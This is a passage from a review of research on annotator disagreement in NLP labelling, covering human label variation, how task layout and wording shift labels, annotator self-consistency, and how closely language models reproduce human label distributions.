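Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early and combative case for this view in *Truth Is a Lie*. They asked annotators which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every annotator chose "treats". Another stated that people in World War II used DDT against the insects that spread typhus because antibiotics were scarce. Annotators disagreed on this one because it implies that antibiotics work against typhus but never states it. Aroyo and Welty could tell from the amount of disagreement how clearly each sentence expressed the relation, which a majority label would have hidden.

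They also object to detailed guidelines. They accept that precise instructions remove disagreement, as Röttger and colleagues later found for hate speech, but argue that such instructions do so by forcing annotators into choices they may not think valid. This objection is good if the researcher wants to know how people read a text, but weaker if the labels are meant to follow a content policy.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their practical proposal doesn't depend on this claim. Whoever wrote a reply either meant it ironically or didn't, but a researcher may still want to know what share of readers would notice the irony.

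Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. Plank uses "human label variation" only for plausible differences and treats slips of attention as errors, but many datasets don't distinguish the two. Plank accepts a single label for questions like whether a picture contains a bird, but for questions like whether a comment is toxic, Plank wants researchers to publish every annotator's answer and score models against the distribution of answers as well as the majority label. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), in a review of research published between 2020 and 2025, call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap".

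Measuring the distribution of labels takes more annotators than finding the majority label. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the spread of answers looked different with 10 annotators per sentence than with 20 or 30, and it stabilized at about 15. The irony and emotion surveys have about five per item. If 40% of all people would call a reply ironic, the share among five annotators will differ from that figure by 17 percentage points on average. The average difference falls to about 10 points with 15 annotators and to between 5 and 6 with 50.

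Aroyo and Welty also discard some answers. They classify a worker as low quality if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with anyone else. This rule is sensible for medical relations, but in an offensiveness survey it could remove the only annotator from a small community.

### Disagreement that survives more raters and more context

If disagreement came only from random slips, it would have no stable pattern. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Removing unreliable workers and unusable answers left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

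For every pair, they set 10 ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which is what we would expect if there were one right answer and people missed it by varying amounts. The second could combine several bell curves, so it could represent two camps of raters. They then checked which model better predicted the 10 ratings. If a second camp appeared only by chance in the ratings used for fitting, including it would make these predictions worse.

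For about 20% of the pairs, a substantial second group of people gave different ratings, and the extra curves generally predicted the new ratings better. For instance, people disagreed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. The ratings for most pairs had a single peak, so the experiment supports the one-label view for most of this material but counts against it for a sizeable minority.

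If the two camps disagreed only because they imagined different situations, more context should have brought them together. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with new material, showing people single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of that rise. But tired raters should scatter their answers instead of forming camps, and the advantage of the several-curve model also rose, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, though it hardly changed between sentences and paragraphs.

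These results rule out independent random slips as the main explanation for the two camps, but many people could still be making the same mistake. If a sentence has a confusing double negative and 30% of readers get it backwards, every new sample will show roughly a 70–30 split even though the 30% are wrong.

### Mistakes inside the distribution

The main objection to using the whole spread of labels as the reference is that it includes mistakes. A person who misses the word "not" adds as much to the distribution as a person who reads carefully and dissents, and a model that reproduced the distribution perfectly would reproduce such slips too. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) want models scored against distributions, but in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* they list attention slips among the causes of disagreement, along with differences between people and ambiguity in the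 texts.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from real differences by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators decided, for 500 sentence pairs, whether one sentence follows from the other, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later, each of them read all 1,933 explanations without names attached and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still thinks their own explanation makes sense.

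For one pair, annotators judged whether newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5, given a statement that they "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". Two annotators said the statement leaves this open because it gives no upper limit. A third, who had evidently misread cents as dollars, said it follows from the statement, but later withdrew the answer. The fourth said the statement contradicts it and also withdrew the answer, although two of the other three annotators thought the fourth's explanation made sense.

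Before the second round, the annotators had given the 500 pairs 878 different labels, or 1.76 per pair. Of these, 129 (15%) turned out to be errors, which left 1.50 per pair. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. If every pair had only one right label, at least 378 of the original labels would have been errors, about three times the number found. Weber-Genzel and colleagues deliberately used material that had divided earlier annotators, so an ordinary collection should contain fewer errors and less valid disagreement.

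The definition of an error is debatable. The annotators saw everyone's explanations before judging their own, so some may have given way to a persuasive colleague without having made a mistake. Others may have stood by a bad answer. One could instead let the other three annotators judge each explanation, and keep a label if at least two of them accept an explanation given for it. This leaves 1.28 labels per pair and an alpha of 0.69, but it reintroduces majority voting at a later stage. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds to estimate how difficult each item is separately from how the annotators consistently differ, so no label has to be declared simply right or wrong.

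VariErr suggests that dropping the rare labels would be a poor way to remove errors. An earlier project had collected 100 crowd workers' answers for the same pairs, and of the 100 labels those workers chose least often, only 35 were errors. Most of the others were unpopular answers that at least one annotator still defended on reflection.

Annotators could give and review reasons for their irony and emotion labels in the same way. The method would catch fewer mistakes in offensiveness ratings. An annotator who overlooked a quotation mark could withdraw a rating, but one who explained, "I'm tired of jokes about my religion," would have no mistake to correct.

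### Getting a distribution from a model

Annotators produce a distribution of labels by giving different answers, but a researcher has to choose a method for getting one from a model, and the methods measure different things.

Most studies run the same prompt many times and count the answers. The result depends on the temperature. If a model assigns a score zᵢ to each possible label, and the label is its next word, it picks label i with probability

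pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model calls a reply ironic in 70% of runs. At 0.6, the setting that Li and colleagues used, it would do so in 80% of runs, at 0.3 in 94%, and close to zero in practically all of them. The model, the question and the reply haven't changed. There is no reason to think that any one of these figures estimates how many people would find the reply ironic.

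Even when the shares of each label match, the spread of a model's answers across runs describes something different from the spread of labels across people. If the same 40% of annotators find two comments offensive, 40% will mark both offensive. A model that answers "offensive" in 40% of its independent runs on each comment will mark both offensive in only 16% of paired runs. The runs do not correspond to individual people, so repeated sampling cannot show whether the same people object to both comments or different people object to each.

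Researchers can also read the model's probabilities directly, before it picks a word. These match the frequencies that endless repetition at a temperature of 1 would give, and they take much less computation to obtain. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski read the probabilities of BERT, an early language model, after training it on the inference task. They looked only at pairs where its top label matched the majority label. The cross-entropy between its probabilities and the human answers was 0.37, while chance alone would have produced 0.03. The probabilities mostly reflected how confident the model was on a dataset as a whole and were a poor guide to which pairs divided people.

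A third method is to ask the model what percentage of annotators would choose each label. Unlike run-to-run variation, the answer is a prediction about people, so it can be right or wrong. It can also express a confident prediction that people will split 60–40, which repeated sampling cannot do well. But models can favour certain numbers. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, asked GPT-3.5 for these percentages on four datasets of offensive, abusive or sexist language and found that it tended towards 80–20 and 20–80 splits. The annotators had been unanimous on between 42% and 86% of the texts, depending on the dataset.

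Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared asking a model for a percentage with sampling its label repeatedly, on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking for a percentage was better at predicting which texts divide people in 95% of 120 matched comparisons, while sampling was usually better at finding the majority label. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that correctly predicted a 60–40 split should have given the majority label all ten times, and it would then have scored badly on predicting disagreement.

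Researchers can also ask several models and treat each as one annotator. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did this with 13 models. In the studies where human coders were fairly reliable, the models' average agreement with a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones, and the models disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that people may disagree too. But the spread depends on which models the researcher includes, and models can share a bias. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), 35 of 500 Bengali social media posts were sarcastic according to the human labels, while four models labelled 33, 12, 7 and 2 as sarcastic. The models labelled between 9 and 26 posts as hateful, compared with 46 in the human labels. Pooling the models' answers would still leave both categories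 far too small.

Finally, a researcher can tell one model to answer as a series of different people, such as a retired teacher and a student. The spread of labels then depends on how the model associates descriptions of people with answers and on which descriptions the researcher wrote. This persona method assumes that a short description of someone predicts how they will label a text, and the evidence for this is mixed.

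### How closely models match people

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition included irony and sarcasm. The irony data were MultiPICo, the larger successor to EPIC. The sarcasm data were about 7,000 replies to short imagined situations, and four to six people rated each reply from 1 to 6. Teams had to predict each text's label distribution and, in a separate task, the label each annotator gave.

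For irony, the organisers added up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of the two labels, so a prediction that is 20 percentage points off on each label scores 0.4. For sarcasm, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it accounts for the order of the labels.

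| Lower is better | Best system | Always the most frequent answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, label distribution | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Irony, individual labels wrong | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |
| Sarcasm, label distribution (scale points) | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Sarcasm, individual error (share of the scale) | 15.6% | 23.9% | 35.2% |

The best irony system missed the share of "ironic" answers by 21 points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave the same typical distribution for every text. Some of this error was unavoidable because each text had only about five annotators. Even a model that knew the true share would miss by about 17 points on replies that 40% of people find ironic, and by about 12 on replies that 10% find ironic. The winning system may therefore have achieved a good part of the possible improvement over the baseline. Predicting individuals'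 irony labels was harder, and only the winner did significantly better than always giving the most frequent label.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning system, a language model further trained on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement and then on each of the competition's datasets. Each prompt contained as many of one annotator's earlier labels as would fit. Like the other two top systems, it predicted each annotator's labels separately and combined the results into a distribution. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the earlier labels produced large gains, while demographic details such as the annotator's age and gender made a negligible difference to this system. Another team, using a smaller model, benefited from demographic information, especially nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the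 results don't show how well the systems would predict the labels of new annotators.

Most researchers who use a model for labelling have no such record of their annotators and simply prompt the model. Ni and colleagues tested this approach with models of five sizes. They compared versions of DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as those in mathematics, with ordinary models built on the same base models. The table shows the average error in the predicted share of annotators, for texts on which at least a third of the annotators were in the minority.

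| Texts that divide people | Ordinary model, direct answer | Ordinary model, step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning-trained model | Small classifier trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

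Ni and colleagues conclude that training models to reason harms their prediction of disagreement, but the averages support a narrower claim. The reasoning-trained models did worse than ordinary models told to reason step by step, but on three of the four rows they did better than ordinary models answering directly. So reasoning seems to help, and the training may reduce the benefit. When Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart differed, the reasoning-trained model had usually reasoned as if all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way.

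All of these errors are large for this set of texts. The minority share always lay between a third and a half, so a program that answered "50%" every time would be off by at most 0.167. That program has an advantage, because its answer is based on how the researchers chose the texts. Their choice also makes some accurate predictions look wrong. If 20% of all people would dissent on a text, two or more of five annotators will dissent about a quarter of the time, and in those cases a model that correctly predicts 20% looks far too confident. On a random sample of texts, the errors for hate speech were smaller, at 0.135 for the best prompted model and 0.115 for the best small classifier.

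In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 Reddit comments, with 28 possible labels, 40 times each through four small or inexpensive models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) from the human answers ranged from 0.453 for Qwen to 0.587 for Claude. A small classifier trained on the same collection reached 0.299, though that score is too favourable if any of the 2,000 comments were in its training data. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Qwen's divergence from 0.547 to 0.454 as its answers became more varied, but this doesn't mean that it got better at identifying which comments people disagree about.

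Inoshita and colleagues checked that separately, by correlating how evenly each model's answers were spread with how evenly people's were. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 for the four models and 0.47 for the classifier. A low average distance can come from cautious answers. Qwen had the lowest divergence of the four partly because it often answered "neutral", which is seldom badly wrong. On a second dataset, which used numerical ratings, it stayed close to the middle of the scale and had the smallest average error, but it followed the differences between texts less well than GPT-5.4-mini or Claude.

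The human distributions in this comparison are also based on few labels, with three to five annotators per comment. Inoshita and colleagues included 500 comments on which no two annotators chose the same emotion. If people in general divide evenly among five emotions and three annotators pick three different ones, a model that gives the true distribution will still score 0.24.

On the comments where all the annotators agreed, the four models' divergences were between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the classifier. Small samples cannot explain these results. The models had instructions to select every emotion that applied, which may account for some of the gap between them and people. A model that always named the annotators' emotion plus one other would split its answers evenly between the two, and that alone gives a divergence of 0.31.

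## The view that human labels are survey answers, shaped by how the question is put

A rating of a comment's offensiveness depends on the comment, the rater and the question. Survey methodologists have known for decades that small changes to a questionnaire can change its results, and some now argue that the same is true of text annotation. They treat a label as an answer to an instrument, their term for everything about how a researcher elicits the answer, including the wording, answer options, order and layout. Changing the instrument may therefore change the human reference, even if the texts stay the same.

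This is a problem for both majority labels and label distributions, because each summarises answers to one version of a question. Hiring more annotators makes the summary more precise, but it cannot show how the same people would have answered another version.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give an example from survey research in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, explain how such effects could arise in annotation. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, recall what is relevant, form a judgement and fit that judgement to one of the options. An annotator rating the email "Need the contract back by noon" must settle what "polite" means, think of comparable emails,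 form an impression and turn it into a number from 1 to 5. Two annotators with the same impression could still choose 2 and 3.

People also take shortcuts, such as picking the first acceptable answer instead of considering all of them, which survey researchers call satisficing. Some respondents say yes whatever the question, and others learn to say no because a yes leads to follow-up questions. Many skip the instructions, especially when they think they already know what a term means.

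Opinion questions are particularly susceptible to these influences because people often have no opinion until asked, and then form one partly from cues in the question and in what came before it. Ratings of offensiveness and politeness are opinions of this kind. The question in crowd-enVENT, which emotion the writer felt, has a factual answer, so wording may matter less there.

Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with surveys is imperfect. Surveys usually estimate something about a population, while annotation projects collect labels to train a program to label new texts. This contrast applies more to engineers than to social scientists, who often want to estimate something like the proportion of comments in a forum that are offensive.

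### Five versions of one task

Kern and colleagues tested the argument on hate speech and offensive language. They selected 3,000 tweets from an older collection, including some that earlier annotators had disagreed on and some that they had not. They then recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. In each version, they collected three labels per tweet for each of the two categories, or about 9,000 labels per category.

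All the annotators read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples, and labelled up to 50 tweets. The versions differed only in the arrangement of the two questions.

| Version | Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet: tick either category, both, or "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
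| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

A researcher who used version D would report a quarter more hate speech than one who used version A, from the same tweets and the same definition.

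Some difference would arise by chance, because each version had its own annotators. If annotators' individual rates of labelling text as hate speech have a standard deviation of, say, 15 percentage points, two groups of 180 will typically differ by about 1.6 points under identical instructions. The gap of 6.7 points between A and D is much too large to have arisen this way, but the gap of 1.4 points between B and C could have. Kern and colleagues report the smaller gap as highly significant (t = 5.93), which is odd because, by a simple calculation, it would be only about two standard errors even if every label had come from a different person.

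Kern and colleagues suspect that version A is the most common design because it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest that annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the categories side by side made them think more about the difference. The hate-speech button also came first in the list, and they regret not testing a version with the buttons reversed. In D and E, each category received fewer positive labels when it came second, possibly because annotators were tired after a first pass through 50 tweets.

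The direction of these effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 33.8% or 35.4% when the questions were on separate screens, depending on their order. Using one screen produced more "offensive" labels in that experiment and fewer in the later one. Eckman and colleagues present separate screens as a clear example of a survey technique that improves labels, but two experiments with opposite results are weak support for that claim.

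Changing the layout also changed many majority labels. Krippendorff's alpha between the majority labels of different versions was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. The layout probably caused only part of this disagreement, because two panels of three people would often reach different majorities even if they saw the same version. Kern and colleagues did not run any version twice to measure how often this happens.

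Their classifiers help with this problem, because training on thousands of labels averages out much of the individual noise. For each version, they trained separate BERT models on 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750. For hate speech, the five sets of models agreed at alphas of 0.75 to 0.84, far higher than the human majorities did. Much of the disagreement between the majorities was therefore probably noise, although the classifiers may also agree because they all started from the same pretrained model. For offensive language, the models trained on versions B to E agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with those trained on version A only at 0.68 to 0.75. That difference looks like a real effect of putting both questions on one screen.

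The classifiers' accuracy varied less. Kern and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative labels that a classifier gets right, against labels from all five versions. It ranged from 0.772 (A) to 0.802 (C) for offensive language and from 0.681 (C) to 0.704 (B) for hate speech. They found no advantage for classifiers tested on labels from the version they were trained on. Offensive-language classifiers tended to score lower when tested on labels from version A, so the same classifier can score higher or lower depending on the layout used to collect the human labels.

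The classifiers also ranked the tweets about equally well. ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a negative one, ranged only from 0.846 to 0.866 for offensive language and from 0.794 to 0.806 for hate speech. This suggests that layout affects how bad a tweet must be before people tick the box more than it affects which tweets they find worse. If so, human labels are more dependable for comparing texts than for estimating how much of a collection is offensive. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, later used the five versions as a reference for how much models' labels change with the task design.

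### The order of texts, definitions and examples

The order of the texts can matter as well as the order of the questions. A very hateful post may make the next one seem mild by comparison, or it may make annotators more likely to see hatred in the next one too. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, checked whether successive labels were correlated in three datasets and found clear evidence that the previous item affects the next label.

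Annotators' labels may also drift gradually during a task. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment by Beck and co-authors in which annotators were less likely to flag tweets that appeared later. The design could not show whether they were tired or had grown used to the material. EPIC's annotators each labelled 200 pairs, which left time for such drift. Showing texts in random order, as Pei and Jurgens did with their emails, does not remove the effect but spreads it over all the texts as noise.

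A definition may make annotators less suggestible, but only if they read it and use it. The short definition that Röttger and colleagues tried did not improve agreement. Survey respondents tend not to open definitions they have to click on, so Eckman and colleagues recommend putting any definition in the question itself, in language a 14-year-old could read. They suspect this would improve labels, but knew of no research that had tested it.

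The definition can also be faulty. The tutorial that Kern and colleagues used defines offensive language as highly offensive language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", and then tells annotators that some tweets contain both. Someone who took the definition literally would never tick both boxes. Annotators are most likely to read it this way when the boxes appear side by side, which may be another reason for the low rates in version A.

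Examples carry a similar risk. In surveys, they remind people of things they might otherwise leave out, but when the examples are all common, people tend to leave out less common things. The three tweets that illustrate hate speech in the same tutorial all contain slurs, so annotators who relied on them could have missed hateful tweets without slurs. All five versions shared these examples, so the experiment cannot show whether that happened. Eckman and colleagues cite work by Parmar and co-authors in which annotators relied too heavily on the examples in their instructions, and warn that this can make models look better than they are. Presumably a model that learns the pattern in the examples scores well on test labels that follow it but does worse on other texts.

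Offering a "don't know" option may matter less. When Beck and co-authors offered one to half of their annotators, fewer than 3% chose it and the overall distribution of labels did not change. This is mildly reassuring about EPIC, which made annotators choose between two buttons.

### Asking the same person again

An annotator can give the same item a different label the second time, even when the task is unchanged. Researchers rarely check for this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

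They then ran their own test on Prolific, with 50 texts for each of four tasks. Sixteen people labelled all the texts and did so again after two weeks, a gap long enough that they were probably not repeating labels from memory.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Positive, negative or objective sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
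| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |

For offensiveness, people contradicted their own earlier label 25.6% of the time, only about a fifth less often than two different people disagreed (31.7%). With two possible labels, people would agree with their own earlier labels 74.4% of the time if they had a settled view of each text but gave the opposite label 15% of the time.

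These figures would be higher on ordinary material, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts that had divided earlier annotators. Sixteen people is also a small group, and some may have been inattentive or changed their minds. Even so, the result makes it harder to read a label distribution as a record of different people's perspectives, since part of a 60–40 split may come from individuals who would answer differently on another day.

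Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two kinds of agreement together would show why people disagree. They expected a text to be a matter of opinion if individuals were consistent but differed from one another, and ambiguous or difficult if they also contradicted themselves. To test this, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications did not explain the agreement figures, and the researchers agreed little with each other, with coefficients between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The idea is still plausible, but this experiment doesn't support it.

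### A statistical model of labelling

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* tries to separate these influences mathematically. It starts from the model that survey researchers use for measurement error, in which every answer is a true value plus an error. For labels, the true value belongs to the text:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here Yᵢⱼₜ is the label that annotator i gives text j on occasion t, μⱼ is the text's true label, and εᵢⱼₜ is the error. The framework then splits the error into three parts:

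εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The first part, βⱼ, is the difficulty of the text, which affects every annotator. The term ρᵢ covers the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as carelessness or a lack of expertise, and σᵢⱼₜ covers passing influences, such as tiredness or a noisy room.

Labels like "ironic" are categories, so in practice the sum is a score for how likely the annotator is to label the text correctly, and a curve converts the score into a probability. With the commonly used logistic curve, a score of 2 means an 88% chance of a correct label. Suppose a careful annotator has that score on an easy text, a difficult text lowers the score by 1.5, and carelessness lowers it by 1. The careful annotator has a 62% chance on the difficult text, while a careless one has a 73% chance on the easy text and 38% on the difficult one. In this example, carelessness lowers the chance of a correct label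 by 15 percentage points on the easy text and 24 on the difficult one.

For matters of opinion, the framework gives each annotator a truth of their own:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term, δᵢⱼ, is the lasting difference between how annotator i reads text j and how people in general read it. An annotator may sincerely find a comment offensive when most people do not. The same annotator may also click the wrong button and give the comment a label they don't agree with. A researcher can tell lasting differences from such slips only if the same person labels the same text more than once.

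The paper also proposes a diagnostic for whether a task behaves as if one shared truth existed. It uses the VariErr data, in which four annotators judged one another's explanations, and models the chance that a judge accepts an annotator's label and explanation for a text:

log odds of acceptance = α + annotator + judge + text + pair

The constant α is the general tendency to accept, and the other four terms raise or lower it for each annotator, judge, text, and pairing of annotator and judge. If there is a single truth, most of the variation in acceptance should come from the texts, because some are hard for everyone. If people instead have lasting views of their own, most of it should come from the annotators and from pairs who regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning.

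| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Text | 0.94 |
| Pair | 0.23 |
| Annotator | 0.02 |

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* concludes that individual truths describe these data better, but its own formula makes this doubtful. The formula for individual truths requires the annotator and pair variances to be much larger than the text variance, and here they are much smaller. The paper also counts large differences between judges as a sign of individual standards, but a strict judge and a lenient one could share the same idea of the right answer. The data do not fit the pattern for a single truth either, since judges varied more than texts. A mixture, which the paper allows for, seems the fairest description.

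A second analysis in the paper gives somewhat better support. Errors measured against a consensus label varied more between texts (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). Errors measured against each annotator's own later verdict varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between texts (0.05). This would fit with annotators judging by their own standards, but it could also mean that some people are more willing than others to withdraw an answer. With only four annotators, one unusual person could account for much of the difference.

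The data are also a weak test of σᵢⱼₜ, the passing influences, because the annotators did not label the texts a second time. The two "trials" in the analysis are two ways of scoring the same answer.

The most important gap for the survey methodologists' argument is that the equations have no term for the instrument. All VariErr annotators had the same instructions, so any effect the wording had on all of them could not be separated from the estimated truth, μⱼ. The paper leaves effects like those Kern and colleagues found to future work. Measuring them requires giving at least two versions of the instructions to comparable people.

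### The AAPOR criteria

Survey researchers have begun to demand this kind of test for AI tools. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), written for a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), proposes four criteria for judging generative AI.

| Criterion | Question | A possible check for labelling |
|---|---|---|
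| Validity | Does the tool do the intended task, and not a superficially similar one? | Experts review a sample of the labels |
| Performance | How well does it do the task, by a measure chosen in advance? | Compare its labels with those of human coders |
| Sensitivity | Do the results change when the prompt, data or model changes slightly? | Reword the prompt or use another model |
| Reliability | Are the results consistent when the same process runs again? | Relabel a fixed set of texts from time to time |

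Rothschild and colleagues put validity first, because a good score means little if the tool is doing a different task. They set no universal pass marks, and they warn that high sensitivity to small changes can be a sign that the task itself is not valid.

Researchers could apply the same criteria to the human reference. Abercrombie and colleagues in effect measured people's reliability, and Kern and colleagues measured their sensitivity. A model can score well on performance by closely matching labels that would have been several points higher or lower under another layout. Comparing the model with human coders would not reveal this unless the coders had also worked with more than one version.

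### Whether better instructions would remove the effect

Someone who believes that each text has one right label can reply that these effects only show bad instructions, and that annotators who answer differently because two buttons have moved were not told clearly what to look for. This is partly right. The contradictory definition of offensive language is a flaw, and detailed guidelines did help annotators agree in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Eckman and colleagues also assume that better wording can help, since they want researchers to test annotation instructions as they would a questionnaire, by interviewing people about how they understand them.

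The five arrangements that Kern and colleagues tried are all reasonable, and their results do not show that any one is best. The definitions stayed the same across all five, so a change of concept cannot explain why the share of items labelled hate speech varied by 6.7 percentage points. Clearer definitions might have reduced that variation, but the experiment did not test this.

If people form their opinion of a comment only when asked for it, there is no earlier opinion to measure, however the question is worded. Detailed guidelines may avoid this problem by having annotators apply a rule instead of giving their opinion, but that would defeat the purpose of a survey like POPQUORN.

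Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts in the same annotation project. The labels would still depend on the layout, but researchers could see by how much, and no single arbitrary choice would determine all the reference labels.

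## The view that human labels have no precedence over model labels

If human labels shift when the layout of a form changes, it is not obvious why they should take precedence whenever a model's label differs. A mismatch can mean that the model is wrong, that the person is wrong, or that the text and the instructions allow both labels, and comparing the two labels does not show which. Some researchers conclude that we should treat a disagreement between a model and a person like one between two people, without presuming that either is right.

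### Fourteen political-science studies

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tests this idea on labelling tasks from 14 published political-science studies. For each study, three people and 13 models labelled the same random sample of 100 texts according to whether a concept, such as negative campaigning, was present. They all used the same codebook, a set of written definitions and rules. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The three people were the paper's authors, doctoral students trained in political science. They did not discuss difficult cases, because anything they settled in conversation would have been missing from the models' instructions.

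Agreement among the coders ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. The table divides the studies at an alpha of 0.4. Its last two columns give roughly the chance that two models picked at random label a text differently.

| | People with one another (α) | Models with people, except Mistral 7B (α) | Models differ, coders unanimous | Models differ, coders split |
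|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 8.5% | 23.9% |

Most models therefore agreed with a person about as well as another person did. The models disagreed with one another about three times as often on texts that split the coders as on other texts. If mismatches came mainly from faults peculiar to models, we would not expect them to cluster on texts that people also find hard.

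Even when two coders disagreed, the models matched the third about 65% of the time. There were only two possible labels, so the third coder's label determined the majority, and the models matched that majority more often than the 50% expected by chance. People and models evidently tended to favour the same reading as the better one.

Experts had this difficulty too. Five subject specialists, split between two of the studies, each labelled 20 texts, 10 on which the models had agreed and 10 on which they had disagreed. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time when the models had agreed and 60% of the time when they had not.

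The study also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States, who labelled 20 texts each. They too disagreed more on the texts that the models disagreed on, but they agreed with the three coders less than the models did. The online workers in POPQUORN, EPIC and crowd-enVENT were not asked to apply a codebook, so this result does not show that their labels are worse than a model's.

Part of the disagreement came from the codebooks. For one task, deciding whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, the coders revised the codebook to add clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. Their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, much as prescriptive instructions raised agreement about hate speech. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the revised codebook, though Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before. Familiarity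 may explain some of the coders' improvement, since they had written the new rules and were labelling the same texts a second time. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the rules helped.

Some texts will remain open to two readings even under clearer rules, and the study proposes reporting a range instead of forcing a label on them. For example, if 100 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 270 of the other 900 express the concept, the share that expresses it is between 27% (counting none of the ambiguous texts) and 37% (counting all of them). Researchers can use disagreement between models to find texts that are likely to be ambiguous, so that people need to review only some of the texts.

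### Shared errors and easy matches

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* concludes that there is little empirical reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone. Its results are evidence against treating one coder's label as the truth. But equal agreement does not imply equal accuracy, because models learn from human writing and may have learned human mistakes. For example, a model that missed the same sarcastic tweets as iSarcasm's readers would agree closely with them. The people who wrote the tweets could expose this shared error, but adding more models or readers would not.

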